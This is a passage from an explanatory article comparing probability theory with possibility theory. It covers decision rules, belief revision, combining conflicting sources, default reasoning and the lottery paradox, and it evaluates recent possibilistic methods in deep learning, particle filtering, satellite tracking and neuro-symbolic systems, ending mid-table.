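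Possibilists disagree about the axioms. *A Qualitative Linear Utility Theory for Spohn's Theory of Epistemic Beliefs* (2013) objects that Dubois and Prade's approach ignores information about independence, which matters when the outcome of one lottery is a ticket for another. *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory* (Giang and Shenoy, 2013) replaces the separate axioms for pessimists and optimists with a single system in which each utility is a pair of numbers.

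### One choice and many

Dubois and colleagues designed their rules for decisions made only once. They say that someone who maximises expected utility averages over the possible results, "acting as if the decision problem is faced repeatedly". In the rocket example, replacing the valve has an expected utility of 0.65, but its actual utility will be either 1 or 0.3. For a single failure, it has only a 50% chance of beating the overhaul. If the engineer faced 100 independent failures with the same probabilities, always replacing the valve would have about a 95% chance of giving a higher total utility than always choosing the overhaul.

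Savage's axioms, however, apply to a single choice and don't assume that it is repeated. The average appears only as a consequence of ranking acts consistently. The utilities can also represent caution. Suppose someone can repeatedly stake all her money on a bet that doubles it with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses everything. After ten rounds, her expected wealth is 357 times her starting wealth, but she has only a 35% chance of having anything left. Continuing to bet has higher expected utility than stopping if her utility is proportional to her wealth. If losing everything is much worse for her than failing to double her money, stopping can have higher expected utility at any point.

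Averages can matter even when the choices differ. Someone may decide on a particular repair, merger or operation only once, but will make thousands of single choices over a lifetime. Good and bad luck tend to balance out over many such choices if their risks are largely independent and no single one is large enough to outweigh the rest. A pessimistic rule can be reasonable for a choice that could ruin someone, but an engineer who applies it to each of 100 rocket failures because each happens only once will probably do worse overall.

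## How does each revise and combine information?

Suppose that the engineer with the failed rocket learns, before choosing a repair, that the valve worked. With Bayes' rule, she drops the valve and divides the remaining probabilities by their total. In general, the probability of B given A is P(B|A) = P(A and B)/P(A). Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Belief Revision with Uncertain Inputs in the Possibilistic Setting*, a paper from the 1990s, describe two possibilistic counterparts. Both start from the equation

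Π(A and B) = Π(B|A) ∗ Π(A),

where ∗ is either the minimum or the product.

| | Valve | Pump | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability after (Bayes' rule) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Possibility before | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Possibility after (minimum form) | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Possibility after (product form) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

In the product form, the engineer divides each remaining degree by the highest one, 0.5. In the minimum form, she raises the most possible remaining cause to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. For the pump, the equation is min(x, 0.5) = 0.5, which is true for any x from 0.5 to 1. Dubois and Prade choose the highest solution, 1, again because we shouldn't rule anything out without a reason.

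The minimum form needs only grades that are in order. If the causes were graded "open", "doubtful" and "far-fetched", the pump would move up to "open" and the software would stay "far-fetched". The product form needs numbers we can divide, and it corresponds to subtracting Spohn's ranks.

However, the minimum form can erase knowledge unrelated to the new information. Suppose the possibility that Hans eats six eggs is 0.6, and the possibility that his neighbour drinks four or more coffees is 0.8, while the possibility that he drinks fewer is 1. If the two don't interact, taking the minimum gives six eggs with many coffees and six eggs with few coffees the same possibility, 0.6. When we learn that Hans ate six eggs, both combinations rise to 1, and we lose the information that many coffees were less plausible. If we use products throughout, the combinations start at 0.48 and 0.6, and dividing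 by 0.6 gives back 0.8 and 1. *Possibilistic Conditioning and Propagation* (2013) compares these two forms with a third and finds that only the product form supports a notion of independent beliefs.

### Learning from a likelihood

Evidence often favours one cause without ruling out the others. Suppose a sensor recorded low pressure, and this reading is more probable under some causes than others. In both theories, the engineer can multiply each cause's degree of probability or possibility by the likelihood of the reading given that cause. She then divides the results by their total in probability theory, or by the highest result in possibility theory.

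| | Valve | Pump | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the reading | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Probability, starting from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Possibility, starting from 1, 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Possibility, starting from total ignorance | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |

Total ignorance gives every cause a possibility of 1, so the last row is the relative likelihood. A Bayesian who starts with equal probabilities gets the same ratios but has to justify the equal probabilities. The minimum form is less suitable for this kind of evidence. Starting from ignorance, it gives 0.2, 1 and 0.4. If all three likelihoods were halved, it would give 0.1, 1 and 0.2, even though the ratios between the likelihoods would be the same.

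However, the product form is inconsistent with interpreting possibilities as upper probabilities. Total ignorance allows every probability distribution over the causes, including one that gives the valve 0.99 and the pump 0.01. After the sensor reading, Bayes' rule lowers the valve's probability from 0.99 to 0.96, which is still far above its possibility of 0.25. If we applied Bayes' rule to every distribution, the valve's probability could still be anything from 0 to 1, so we would have learned nothing. The product form lets us learn from total ignorance, but its results are no longer bounds on the probabilities a Bayesian could hold.

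### Reports that may be wrong

A technician may say only that the valve probably worked. In probability theory, the engineer can revise her beliefs on such a report with Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. If the report makes her 90% sure that the valve worked, she assigns a probability of 0.1 to the valve and divides the remaining 0.9 between the pump and the software in their old ratio, 0.54 to 0.36. In Dubois and Prade's possibilistic version, a necessity of 0.9 that the valve worked lowers the valve's possibility to 0.1. In the product form, the pump then has a possibility of 1 and the software 0.4.

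Dubois and Prade point out that we have to decide what an uncertain report means. Suppose the engineer is already certain to degree 0.8 that the software worked, and a technician reports the same with certainty 0.3. If the report is a correction that replaces the engineer's judgement, her certainty falls to 0.3. If it is extra evidence from an unreliable source, the minimum form leaves her certainty at 0.8.

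### Two sources

How to combine sources depends on whether they are independent. Suppose a witness says that a driver was speeding, and this report alone would raise the probability of speeding from 0.5 to 0.8. If a second, independent witness says the same, we multiply 0.8 by 0.8 and 0.2 by 0.2, then rescale the results to sum to 1, which gives speeding a probability of 0.94. But if the second witness is only repeating what the first one told him, this calculation counts one observation twice, and ten such reports would make speeding seem about a million times as probable as not speeding.

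In possibility theory, a witness's report that a driver was speeding might give speeding a possibility of 1 and not speeding 0.25. The minimum of two such reports is again 1 and 0.25, and so is the minimum of ten. Taking the minimum therefore never counts a repeated report twice, but it also gives ten independent witnesses no more weight than one. Multiplying the possibilities reinforces agreement, just as multiplying probabilities does. A probabilist who knows that the second witness is repeating the first can avoid double counting by treating the second report as equally likely whether or not the driver was speeding. The minimum appeals mainly to people who don't know how their sources are connected.

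### Zadeh's two doctors

In Zadeh's famous example of what can go wrong when sources disagree, two doctors examine a patient. One is 99% sure of meningitis, the other is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour.

*Dempster's rule*, named after the statistician Arthur Dempster, combines weights on sets of possible answers. It multiplies each weight from one source by each weight from the other and gives the product to the overlap of their two sets. If the sets don't overlap, the rule discards the product, and it rescales whatever is left so that the total is 1. Here the doctors overlap only on the tumour, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which rescaling turns into 1:

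| | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor's probabilities | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Second doctor's probabilities | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First doctor's possibilities | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Second doctor's possibilities | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Minimum, rescaled | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The rescaled minimum gives the same answer as Dempster's rule, but before rescaling, no diagnosis has a possibility above 0.01. *Possibilistic logic*, by Dubois, Lang and Prade, uses the highest possibility, called the *height*, as the degree to which the sources are consistent. A height close to 0 is a warning that at least one doctor is probably wrong. The 99.99% of the weight that Dempster's rule discards as contradictory can serve as a similar warning, but rescaling removes the warning in both cases.

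The maximum keeps both doctors' diagnoses and still gives the tumour only 0.01. It suits cases where one source is wrong and we don't know which. When both sources are right, it discards information. If one reliable doctor has ruled out only concussion and another only a tumour, the minimum leaves only meningitis, while the maximum leaves all three diagnoses open.

The strange conclusion about the tumour is correct if we take the zeros literally, since each doctor has then ruled out the other's diagnosis, but few doctors would be so sure. Suppose that each gives 98.9% to their own diagnosis, 0.1% to the other doctor's and 1% to the tumour. Dempster's rule then gives meningitis and concussion 48% each and the tumour only 5%. The rescaled minimum does worse, because it still gives the tumour 1 and the other two diagnoses only 0.09. It uses only the lower of each diagnosis's two degrees, so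 the result doesn't reflect that both doctors doubt the tumour.

Bychkova, Bychkov and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox*, present possibility theory as a fundamental solution to this problem. They propose combining possibilities by taking the minimum, but their results (1 for meningitis, 1 for concussion and 0.01 for the tumour) come from taking the maximum. When they work through the case in detail, they list the two doctors' degrees of possibility separately and never combine them. In that version, neither doctor gives any diagnosis a possibility of 1, although the theory requires each to do so for at least one diagnosis. They sensibly advise that a program should report the conflict so that the doctors can order more tests. But they also recommend reporting the weight that Dempster's rule discards, so this advice doesn't depend on possibility theory.

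### Combining studies with guaranteed error rates

A possibilistic inferential model gives the true value a possibility of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. Cella (2026), in *Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion*, shows that the usual ways of combining possibilities can break this guarantee. If three independent studies each give the true value a possibility of 0.05 or less 5% of the time, the minimum of the three possibilities is that low about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). Rescaling the combined possibilities doesn't restore the guarantee in general.

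Cella therefore adds a correction before rescaling. The corrected degree is the frequency with which the true value would get a combined degree that is at least as low. Suppose that two studies each give some value a possibility of 0.2:

| | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Combined degree | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Corrected, if the studies are independent | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Corrected, if their dependence is unknown | 0.4 | 0.4 |

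When independent studies agree, the corrected product gives stronger evidence against the value than either study alone, while the corrected minimum gives weaker evidence. If we don't know how the studies are related, both rules give 0.4. The uncorrected product does especially badly when the second study repeats the first, because the true value then gets 0.04 or less 20% of the time. Cella proves that multiplying the product by a constant can't correct it for every kind of dependence. For two studies, doubling the square root of the product corrects it however the studies are related.

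In a simulation with three small studies, Cella reduced the average width of the 90% confidence intervals from 1.26 to 0.83 by giving more weight to the more precise studies. In another example, ten analyses used different random splits of the same 500 observations. Taking the maximum of their results needed no correction and gave a sharper result than averaging them, although the usual advice is to take the maximum only when a source may be unreliable. All these results require sources with known error rates, so they can't settle the dispute between Zadeh's doctors.

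### Birds, penguins and flight

Conditioning also explains how a general rule can give way to an exception. If all birds fly, all penguins are birds and no penguin flies, then classical logic implies that there are no penguins. With "generally" in place of "all", each rule only puts its best example above any exception, which gives the least specific ranking from earlier, with levels of 1, 2/3 and 1/3. We can then learn that an animal is a bird, or that it is a penguin, using the minimum form:

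| World | Possibility given "bird" | Possibility given "penguin" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bird that flies | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary bird that doesn't fly | 2/3 | 0 |
| Penguin that doesn't fly | 2/3 | 1 |
| Penguin that flies | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If we know only that the animal is a bird, "it flies" has a necessity of 1/3. If we then learn that it is a penguin, we withdraw that conclusion, and "it doesn't fly" has a necessity of 2/3.

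*Coping with the Limitations of Rational Inference* (Benferhat, Dubois and Prade, 2013) compares drawing conclusions from the least specific ranking that fits the rules with a more cautious method, which accepts a conclusion only if it holds in every ranking that fits them. The cautious method doesn't support the conclusion that red birds fly, because some rankings make red birds an exception. The least specific ranking treats red birds like other birds, so it implies that they fly.

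That ranking has its own limits. Suppose we add the rule that birds generally have wings. A penguin that doesn't fly is already on the second level because it breaks the flight rule. A wingless penguin breaks one more rule of the same priority but stays on the same level, so we can't conclude that penguins have wings. Benferhat and colleagues argue that this happens because we left out something we know, that a bird can be unusual in one respect and normal in others. They add this as an independence constraint. *Exceptional Subclasses in Qualitative Probability* (2013) uses a different ranking that does let us conclude that penguins have wings, but offers no procedure for calculating it from the rules.

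Missing rules can also lead to false conclusions. *A Constraint Logic Programming Approach for Computing Ordinal Conditional Functions* (2011) adds the rule that kiwis are birds to a similar set of rules. The resulting ranking implies that kiwis have wings, but also that they fly, because the rule that kiwis don't fly is missing.

### Probabilities close to 1

Pearl interpreted such rules using probability. "Birds fly" means that P(flies | bird) is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a very small number. A conclusion follows if we can bring its probability as close to 1 as we like by making ε small enough. For example, if two conclusions about birds each have a probability of at least 1 − ε, the probability that both are true is at least 1 − 2ε, which also approaches 1 as ε shrinks.

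Pearl's approach leads to the same reasoning as possibility theory. Boutilier (2013), in *Modal Logics for Qualitative Possibility and Beliefs*, shows that the most natural possibilistic version of "if A, then generally B" is identical to Pearl's. Friedman and Halpern, in *Plausibility Measures and Default Reasoning*, explain the agreement through a more general kind of measure that covers both. According to *Probabilistic Default Reasoning with Conditional Constraints*, the least specific ranking gives the same conclusions as Pearl's System Z, which ranks rules by how specific they are.

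The agreement depends on letting ε shrink towards 0. If each of 20 rules about birds has exceptions in 5% of cases, the exceptions could together cover every bird, leaving none that satisfies all 20. A program therefore can't treat each such rule as true and combine them freely.

### A lottery with 1,000 tickets

Kyburg's *lottery paradox*, from 1961, shows the same difficulty in a simple case. Exactly one of 1,000 tickets will win, and all have the same chance. Suppose that someone believes every statement with a probability of at least 0.99. "Ticket 1 will lose" has a probability of 0.999, so she believes it, and she believes the same of every other ticket. But these beliefs together imply that no ticket will win, which she knows is false. Under her rule, she can combine at most ten of these beliefs, because "tickets 1 to 10 will all lose" has a probability of 0.99, but "tickets 1 to 11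 will all lose" has a probability of only 0.989.

Kyburg (2013) notes in *Probabilistic Acceptance* that a higher threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a larger lottery brings it back. Another idea is to accept probable statements one at a time if they don't contradict earlier ones. Someone who started with ticket 1 would accept that tickets 1 to 999 will lose and conclude that ticket 1,000 will win. Starting with a different ticket could lead to a different predicted winner.

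If A and B each have a necessity above 0, so does "A and B", because N(A and B) is the smaller of N(A) and N(B). Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Numerical representations of acceptance*, see this as a reason to model accepted beliefs with necessity rather than probability. But in the lottery, it means giving up the beliefs about individual tickets. If "this ticket will lose" had a necessity above 0 for every ticket, so would "every ticket will lose", although one ticket must win. At least one ticket must therefore have a possibility of 1 of winning, and since we have no reason to distinguish between the tickets, they all must. "Ticket 1 will lose" then has a necessity of 0, even with a billion tickets.

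A few probability measures also let someone who believes two things believe both together. If she believes whatever is more probable than not, Dubois and Prade prove that her beliefs are closed under "and" only if one world has a probability above 1/2 or two worlds have 1/2 each. New information can destroy this property. If four worlds have probabilities of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, ruling out the first leaves three worlds with a probability of 1/3 each. She then believes that the actual world is not the second and that it is not the third, but she does not believe that it is neither.

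In *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) give the condition under which beliefs are deductively closed, for any probability threshold above 1/2. All the beliefs must follow from a core set of worlds, and each world in the core must be more probable than all the worlds outside the core combined. If the valve and the pump each have a probability of 0.48 and the software has 0.04, a threshold of 0.9 meets the condition, with "valve or pump" as the core. With 1,000 equally probable tickets, only a threshold above 0.999 meets it, and then the only remaining beliefs are certainties.

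Kyburg doesn't think a probabilist needs beliefs to combine freely, and in *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) he argues that anyone who relies on several premises at once should check that they are probable enough together. *Comparative Uncertainty, Belief Functions and Accepted Beliefs* (2013) finds possibility theory fully compatible with logical reasoning about accepted beliefs, but grants that combining partial beliefs with "and" isn't always plausible. A lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner supports Kyburg. Each further ticket lowers the probability that all the chosen tickets will lose by only 0.001, so "tickets 1 to 100 will all lose" still has a probability of 0.9, although its necessity is 0.

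### Contradictions in possibilistic logic

In possibilistic logic, a conclusion is as certain as the weakest statement used to reach it. If there are several ways to reach it, the strongest one counts. Lang and colleagues give an example in which two statements support Peter's election victory to degree 0.6. They then add that Peter will be the victim of an affair (certainty 0.3) and that he will lose if he is (certainty 0.9). Together, these support his defeat to degree 0.3.

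In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so these statements would be useless together. Possibilistic logic instead measures how contradictory they are. The possibility of a world is 1 minus the highest certainty of any statement that is false in it. In the most possible world, the hostages are free, there is no affair and Peter wins. Only the statement with certainty 0.3 is false there, so that world has a possibility of 0.7. This is the height, as with the two doctors, and the *degree of inconsistency* is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Conclusions with a certainty above 0.3 still hold, so Peter's victory still has a certainty of 0.6.

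However, the program loses every statement with a certainty of 0.3 or less, even those unrelated to the contradiction. If an expert had also predicted, with a certainty of 0.2, that it would rain on election day, the program could no longer use the prediction. Researchers call this the *drowning problem*. It also prevents the program from concluding that penguins have wings. The ranking in *Possibility and Necessity Functions over Non-classical Logics* (Besnard and Lang, 2013) gives the rules about penguins a higher degree than the rules about birds. For a penguin, the contradiction about flight has the same degree as "birds fly" and "birds have wings", so the program loses both rules.

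Besnard and Lang also explored a repair that defines necessity over a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. *Possibilistic Logic over a Logic of Formal Inconsistency* (Jain and Basu, 2026) develops this approach into a full possibilistic logic with rules of proof. In this logic, a statement and its negation can both be true, and a special symbol marks statements that behave classically.

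In Jain and Basu's example, a self-driving car's camera detects a pedestrian with certainty 0.85, its radar detects no pedestrian with certainty 0.75, and its laser scanner detects a red light with certainty 0.9. The new logic keeps all three readings and gives the contradiction a degree of 0.75. Jain and Basu suggest that the car could switch to an emergency mode whenever this degree reaches 0.5.

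Ordinary possibilistic logic would also handle this case. With a degree of inconsistency of 0.75, it would keep both the pedestrian and the red light because their certainties are higher. The new logic has an advantage only if the red light's certainty is 0.75 or less, because ordinary possibilistic logic would then lose it. That advantage comes with the loss of some familiar inferences. In the new logic, we can't conclude that the light is red from "the light is red or the scanner is faulty" and "the scanner is not faulty" unless we also mark "the scanner is faulty" as behaving classically.

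## What have direct comparisons found?

Few researchers have used probability and possibility on the same task and counted the errors. *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, by Ben Wise and Max Henrion, describes an early attempt that tested rules for diagnosing four types of nuclear reactor accident from ten symptoms. Wise and Henrion gave the symptoms of one accident a probability of 95% and the other symptoms 5%, and used maximum entropy to calculate a reference answer. They scored simpler methods on a scale where 1 means agreement with the reference and 0 means no better than random guessing.

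In the test reported in detail, fuzzy rules that took minimums and maximums scored −0.37 on the intermediate conclusions and 0.23 on the accidents. A probabilistic shortcut that treated everything as independent scored 0.70 and −0.12. Neither method was reliable. Both were scored against a probability calculation, so the test measured how closely they matched that calculation, not whether they were correct. More recent studies use tasks with known answers, such as labelled images and simulated tracks.

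### Training a network to show what it doesn't know

An image classifier gives each class a probability, and it can be very confident about a picture unlike anything in its training data. Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, propose a training method called DAPPr to reveal this kind of ignorance. The network gives a degree of possibility to every set of class probabilities p, instead of choosing just one. It does this by producing a number αₖ for each class k, with total α₀:

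π(p) = product over all classes of (pₖα₀/αₖ)^αₖ.

Suppose the classes are "cat" and "dog", and the network produces 6 and 2. The most possible probability of "cat" is 6/8 = 0.75, and a probability of 0.5 has a possibility of 0.35. If the network produces 60 and 20, 0.75 is still the most possible value, but the possibility of 0.5 falls to 0.00003. A larger total therefore indicates a more certain prediction. Ni and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty by dividing the number of classes by this total, α₀, which gives 0.25 in the first case and 0.025 in the second.

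They derive the training method as follows:

1. The possibility of each setting of the network's weights is its relative likelihood, given the training data.
2. The possibility of a prediction for an image is the highest possibility of any weights that produce it.
3. Searching all the weights is infeasible, so they assume that a large network can change its prediction for one training image without fitting the others any worse. The possibility of a prediction is then simply the probability it gives to the correct label.
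4. Training finds the prediction whose possibility most exceeds this target, and lowers it.
5. A penalty on the α values of the wrong classes stops the network from becoming arbitrarily confident.

A test of the assumption in step 3 forced a network to accept random labels for single images. The loss on the other images changed by only about 0.25, out of a total of about 320. But possibility depends on the difference in loss, and a difference of 0.25 lowers a degree of possibility from 1 to 0.78.

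If, as the derivation assumes, a network can change its prediction for any single image without penalty, then every prediction for a new image has a possibility of 1, even if the image is almost identical to one in the training data. DAPPr's useful outputs for new images must therefore come from how networks generalise, which the derivation doesn't explain.

Ni and colleagues tested DAPPr on pictures of 200 bird species and 120 dog breeds. They also mixed the test pictures with images from three unrelated collections, and scored how well epistemic uncertainty separated the two kinds. A perfect score is 100. The scores for unfamiliar images below are averages over the three collections:

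| Method | Birds: accuracy | Birds: unfamiliar images | Dogs: accuracy | Dogs: unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.2% | 62.4 | 56.4% | 80.9 |
| R-EDL | 51.8% | 71.0 | 53.7% | 85.3 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 52.6% | 69.2 | 61.1% | 86.1 |
| DAPPr without the penalty | 49.6% | 53.7 | 58.1% | 73.0 |
| DAPPr | 56.0% | 72.2 | 61.6% | 85.5 |

R-EDL is an *evidential* method, which also produces a number for each class but uses these numbers to describe a probability distribution over p. DAPPr was clearly more accurate than R-EDL, but only slightly better at recognising unfamiliar images. An ensemble, the standard way to approximate a Bayesian answer, averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. It did slightly better than DAPPr on unfamiliar images in the dog test, but required ten networks. Combining the two approaches in an ensemble of DAPPr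 networks worked better than either alone, with 61.8% accuracy on birds and an average of 77.5 on unfamiliar images.

Without the penalty, DAPPr was worse at recognising unfamiliar images than a model trained in the ordinary way. Ni and colleagues justify the penalty by the principle that plausibility shouldn't exceed what the evidence supports, but the penalty doesn't follow from the first four steps. It also doesn't improve every method, since adding it to the original evidential method cut accuracy on bird images to below 1%. The gains come from a particular combination of loss and penalty, and the experiment doesn't show how much of them is due to possibility theory.

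The bird test had only about 27 training pictures per species, which helps explain the low accuracies. In practice, most people would start with a network already trained on a large image collection. Ni and colleagues did this in a separate test with 1,000 classes, and DAPPr again scored higher than the methods they compared it with. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes, the newest evidential method beat DAPPr at recognising unfamiliar images, scoring 80.6 to 79.1 on one collection and 75.4 to 73.3 on the other.

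They also fine-tuned a language model, Mistral-7B, to answer science questions, and measured its *expected calibration error*, the average gap between its confidence and the share of answers it got right. The error was 11.3 percentage points with ordinary training, 8.9 with an ensemble, 3.1 with DAPPr and 2.3 with an evidential method designed for language models. DAPPr was better than the evidential method at recognising questions from three other collections. But a model can still answer such questions correctly, so recognising them doesn't necessarily help anyone decide which answers to trust.

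### A possibilistic rule for adjusting weights

Singh, Wongso and colleagues (2025), in *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference*, used possibility theory to choose a neural network's weights. Ordinary *variational inference* replaces a complicated probability distribution over the weights with the closest simple one. Singh and colleagues do the same with possibility distributions, and measure closeness by the largest ratio between the two distributions' degrees of possibility at any point. In one version of their method, the simple distribution lies below the complicated one. In another it lies above, which is more cautious because it doesn't understate any possibility.

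After several approximations, both versions lead to a rule for adjusting each weight, which Singh and colleagues call CBOpt. For the cautious version, the rule is

new weight = old weight − ρ(g + δ × old weight)/(h + δ − ϑ).

Here ρ is the learning rate, g is a running average of the loss's slope, h is a running average of the squared slope, and δ sets how strongly the rule favours small weights. The number ϑ sets how narrow the simple possibility distribution is. It is the only part of the formula that comes from that distribution, and without it the rule resembles existing methods.

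In two of the three variants tested, ϑ is a fixed multiple γ of h + δ. The denominator then becomes (1 − γ)(h + δ), which has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.5, for example, the steps are twice as large. The version that looks for a distribution below the target uses γ above 1 and reverses the sign, which again only changes the learning rate. By these formulas, tuning the learning rate could produce the same results without using possibility.

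On CIFAR-100, the variant with a constant ϑ compared with other methods as follows:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Recognising unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 64.9% | 9.6 | 72.0 |
| IVON (probabilistic variational method) | 60.7% | 7.1 | 70.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 64.9% | 7.4 | 71.8 |
| CBOpt | 67.1% | 9.5 | 72.7 |

Monte Carlo dropout averages 64 predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, and IVON averages 64 made with randomly drawn weights. CBOpt makes only one prediction, so it needs much less computation to use, but its calibration error was higher than dropout's on all three data sets. On the easier CIFAR-10, it performed almost the same as plain gradient descent, with an accuracy of 91.0% against 90.9% and a calibration error of 3.8 against 3.9. Dropout had an accuracy of 92.3% and a calibration error of 1.0.

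The baseline on CIFAR-100 was also rather weak. Plain gradient descent reached only 64.9% accuracy, while the same kind of network can exceed 75% with standard training. Singh and colleagues tuned the methods extensively only on their smallest data set, and took the settings for the larger ones from earlier work on IVON. Better tuning of the baseline could therefore erase a gain of two percentage points.

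### Following a submarine by sound

A submarine's sonar can measure the direction of another vessel but not its distance. To work out the distance, the crew has to change course and combine many bearings. The usual method is a *particle filter*, which tracks thousands of guesses, called particles, about the other vessel's position and speed. The filter moves each particle forward in time, gives more weight to those that fit the next bearing, and resamples to make more copies of the particles that fit well.

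Ristic, Houssineau and Arulampalam (2018), in *Robust TMA using the possibility particle filter*, compared a probabilistic particle filter with a possibilistic one. In the possibilistic filter, each particle's weight is a degree of possibility, the highest weight is always 1, and maximums replace the sums in the probabilistic formulas. Both filters used a bell-shaped curve with a spread of 1 degree to model bearing errors.

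When the errors did follow this curve, the two filters were equally accurate over 500 simulated runs with 20,000 particles. Their errors were close to the theoretical minimum, and neither filter ever lost the target. Ristic and colleagues then used fewer particles and drew the errors from distributions with heavier tails, in which large errors are more common. They counted the share of runs in which the final position was wrong by more than 1 km:

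| Actual errors | Standard, 2,000 particles | Possibilistic, 2,000 particles | Standard, 5,000 particles | Possibilistic, 5,000 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very heavy tails | 45.2% | 25.0% | 33.4% | 19.0% |
| Heavy tails | 23.4% | 5.4% | 13.2% | 4.2% |
| Slightly heavy tails | 16.4% | 2.0% | 7.0% | 0.8% |
| Bell-shaped, as assumed | 7.2% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |

The possibilistic filter was better in every row, including the last, where the error model was correct. Some of its advantage must therefore come from making better use of a small number of particles.

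Its method of resampling may explain this. Both filters reduce a particle's weight by the same factor when a bearing disagrees with it. For an error of 4 degrees, the factor is about 0.0003. But the standard filter then copies particles in proportion to their weights, while the possibilistic filter spreads the copies as evenly as it can without giving any particle a probability above its possibility. Suppose that four particles have possibilities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1:

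| Possibility | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being copied, in proportion to weight | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Chance of being copied, spread evenly | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With thousands of particles, the difference is much greater. A particle with a possibility of 0.01 can have the same chance of being copied as the best one, so the filter still has some particles near the target after a misleading bearing. The maximum rule makes this easy, because the number of copies in a region doesn't affect the highest possibility there. A probabilistic filter could also resample more evenly if it corrected the weights afterwards. Testing such a filter would show how much the maximum rule itself contributes.

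Another missing baseline is a probabilistic filter designed to handle large errors. If engineers suspect that sonar sometimes gives wildly wrong bearings, they can assume a heavy-tailed error distribution. Researchers have built robust probabilistic filters for related problems. *The one step fixed-lag particle smoother* (2023) considers a target that turns when the filter's model assumes it will travel in a straight line. Filters that allowed for more random movement could still follow a target that kept going straight, though with a small and growing error. In the turn, only a filter that used a smoother to improve its predictions did reasonably well, and that filter was also probabilistic.

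### Tracking satellites with a changing region

In *The Epistemic Support-Point Filter (ESPF)*, Jah and Haslett (2025) compared their possibilistic filter with an unscented Kalman filter, a standard method that describes uncertainty by a best estimate and a bell-shaped spread, and moves a few carefully chosen points through the equations of motion. The possibilistic filter starts with a region in which every state is fully possible. It rejects points that conflict with a new measurement, then places new ones around the rest, spreading them more widely when measurements are surprising.

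Their simulations gave these final position errors:

| Case | Kalman filter | Support-point filter |
|---|---|---|
| Low orbit, normal conditions | 1.05 km | 0.97 km |
| Low orbit, wrong starting position and a biased station | 1.44 km | 0.73 km |
| High orbit, satellite changes its area | 4.30 km | 1.09 km |

The differences are large when the model is wrong, but they are weak evidence for possibility theory. Jah and Haslett report one error per filter in each case, with no measure of how much it would vary between runs. They give the station's bias as 0.00016 arcseconds in one place and 10 arcseconds in another. In the third case, they attribute the Kalman filter's problems to a change in drag, but there is almost no air that far from Earth, so a larger area should barely affect the satellite's path.

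The comparison also changes several things at once. The possibilistic filter widens its spread after surprising measurements, which is a sensible response to a wrong model. Adaptive Kalman filters do the same, but the Kalman filter in this test did not. The possibilistic filter also uses a probabilistic step, finding its best estimate by averaging the points with weights that add up to 1.

### Joining networks to logical rules

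*Neuro-symbolic* systems combine a neural network with logical rules. For example, a network might recognise handwritten digits while rules determine their sum. If the rules also help to train the network, designers need a way to calculate how well its outputs satisfy a rule and how changing an output would improve the fit.

Suppose a rule requires "A or B", and the network gives A a degree of 0.6 and B a degree of 0.3. We can calculate how well these outputs satisfy the rule, and how much the result would rise if either output rose by 0.01:

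| Reading of "or" | Degree of satisfaction | Gain from raising A | Gain from raising B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, if A and B are independent | 0.72 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Maximum | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz: a + b, up to 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Training with the maximum raises only the higher output, so an early mistake can reinforce itself. Training with the Łukasiewicz rule raises both outputs equally but stops once they add up to 1. Two outputs of 0.5 therefore count as fully satisfying the constraint, although two independent events with these probabilities would both fail to occur a quarter of the time. Training with the probabilistic reading continues until at least one output reaches 1.

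The fuzzy readings can also depend on a rule's wording. For example, "A or A" means the same as "A". If A has a value of 0.6, probability gives both statements 0.6, but the Łukasiewicz rule gives "A or A" a degree of 1. Using the maximum avoids this problem, but Elkan's examples showed that it can still give different degrees to other equivalent statements.

The drawback of probability is the amount of computation it requires. In *Π-NeSy*, Baaj and Marquis (2025) note that exact inference in DeepProbLog, a leading probabilistic system, requires a kind of counting that becomes infeasible for large problems. Their own system turns a neural network's probabilities into possibilities and combines them with minimums and maximums. This takes about as much computation as multiplying a vector by a matrix.

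They illustrate it with the question of whether two images show the same digit, when each must be 0 or 1. Suppose the network gives the first image a 0.9 probability of being 0, and the second a 0.3 probability. The possibilities of 0 and 1 are then 1 and 0.1 for the first image, and 0.3 and 1 for the second. If the rules are certain, the possibility of each pair is the smaller of its two degrees:

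| Pair of digits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
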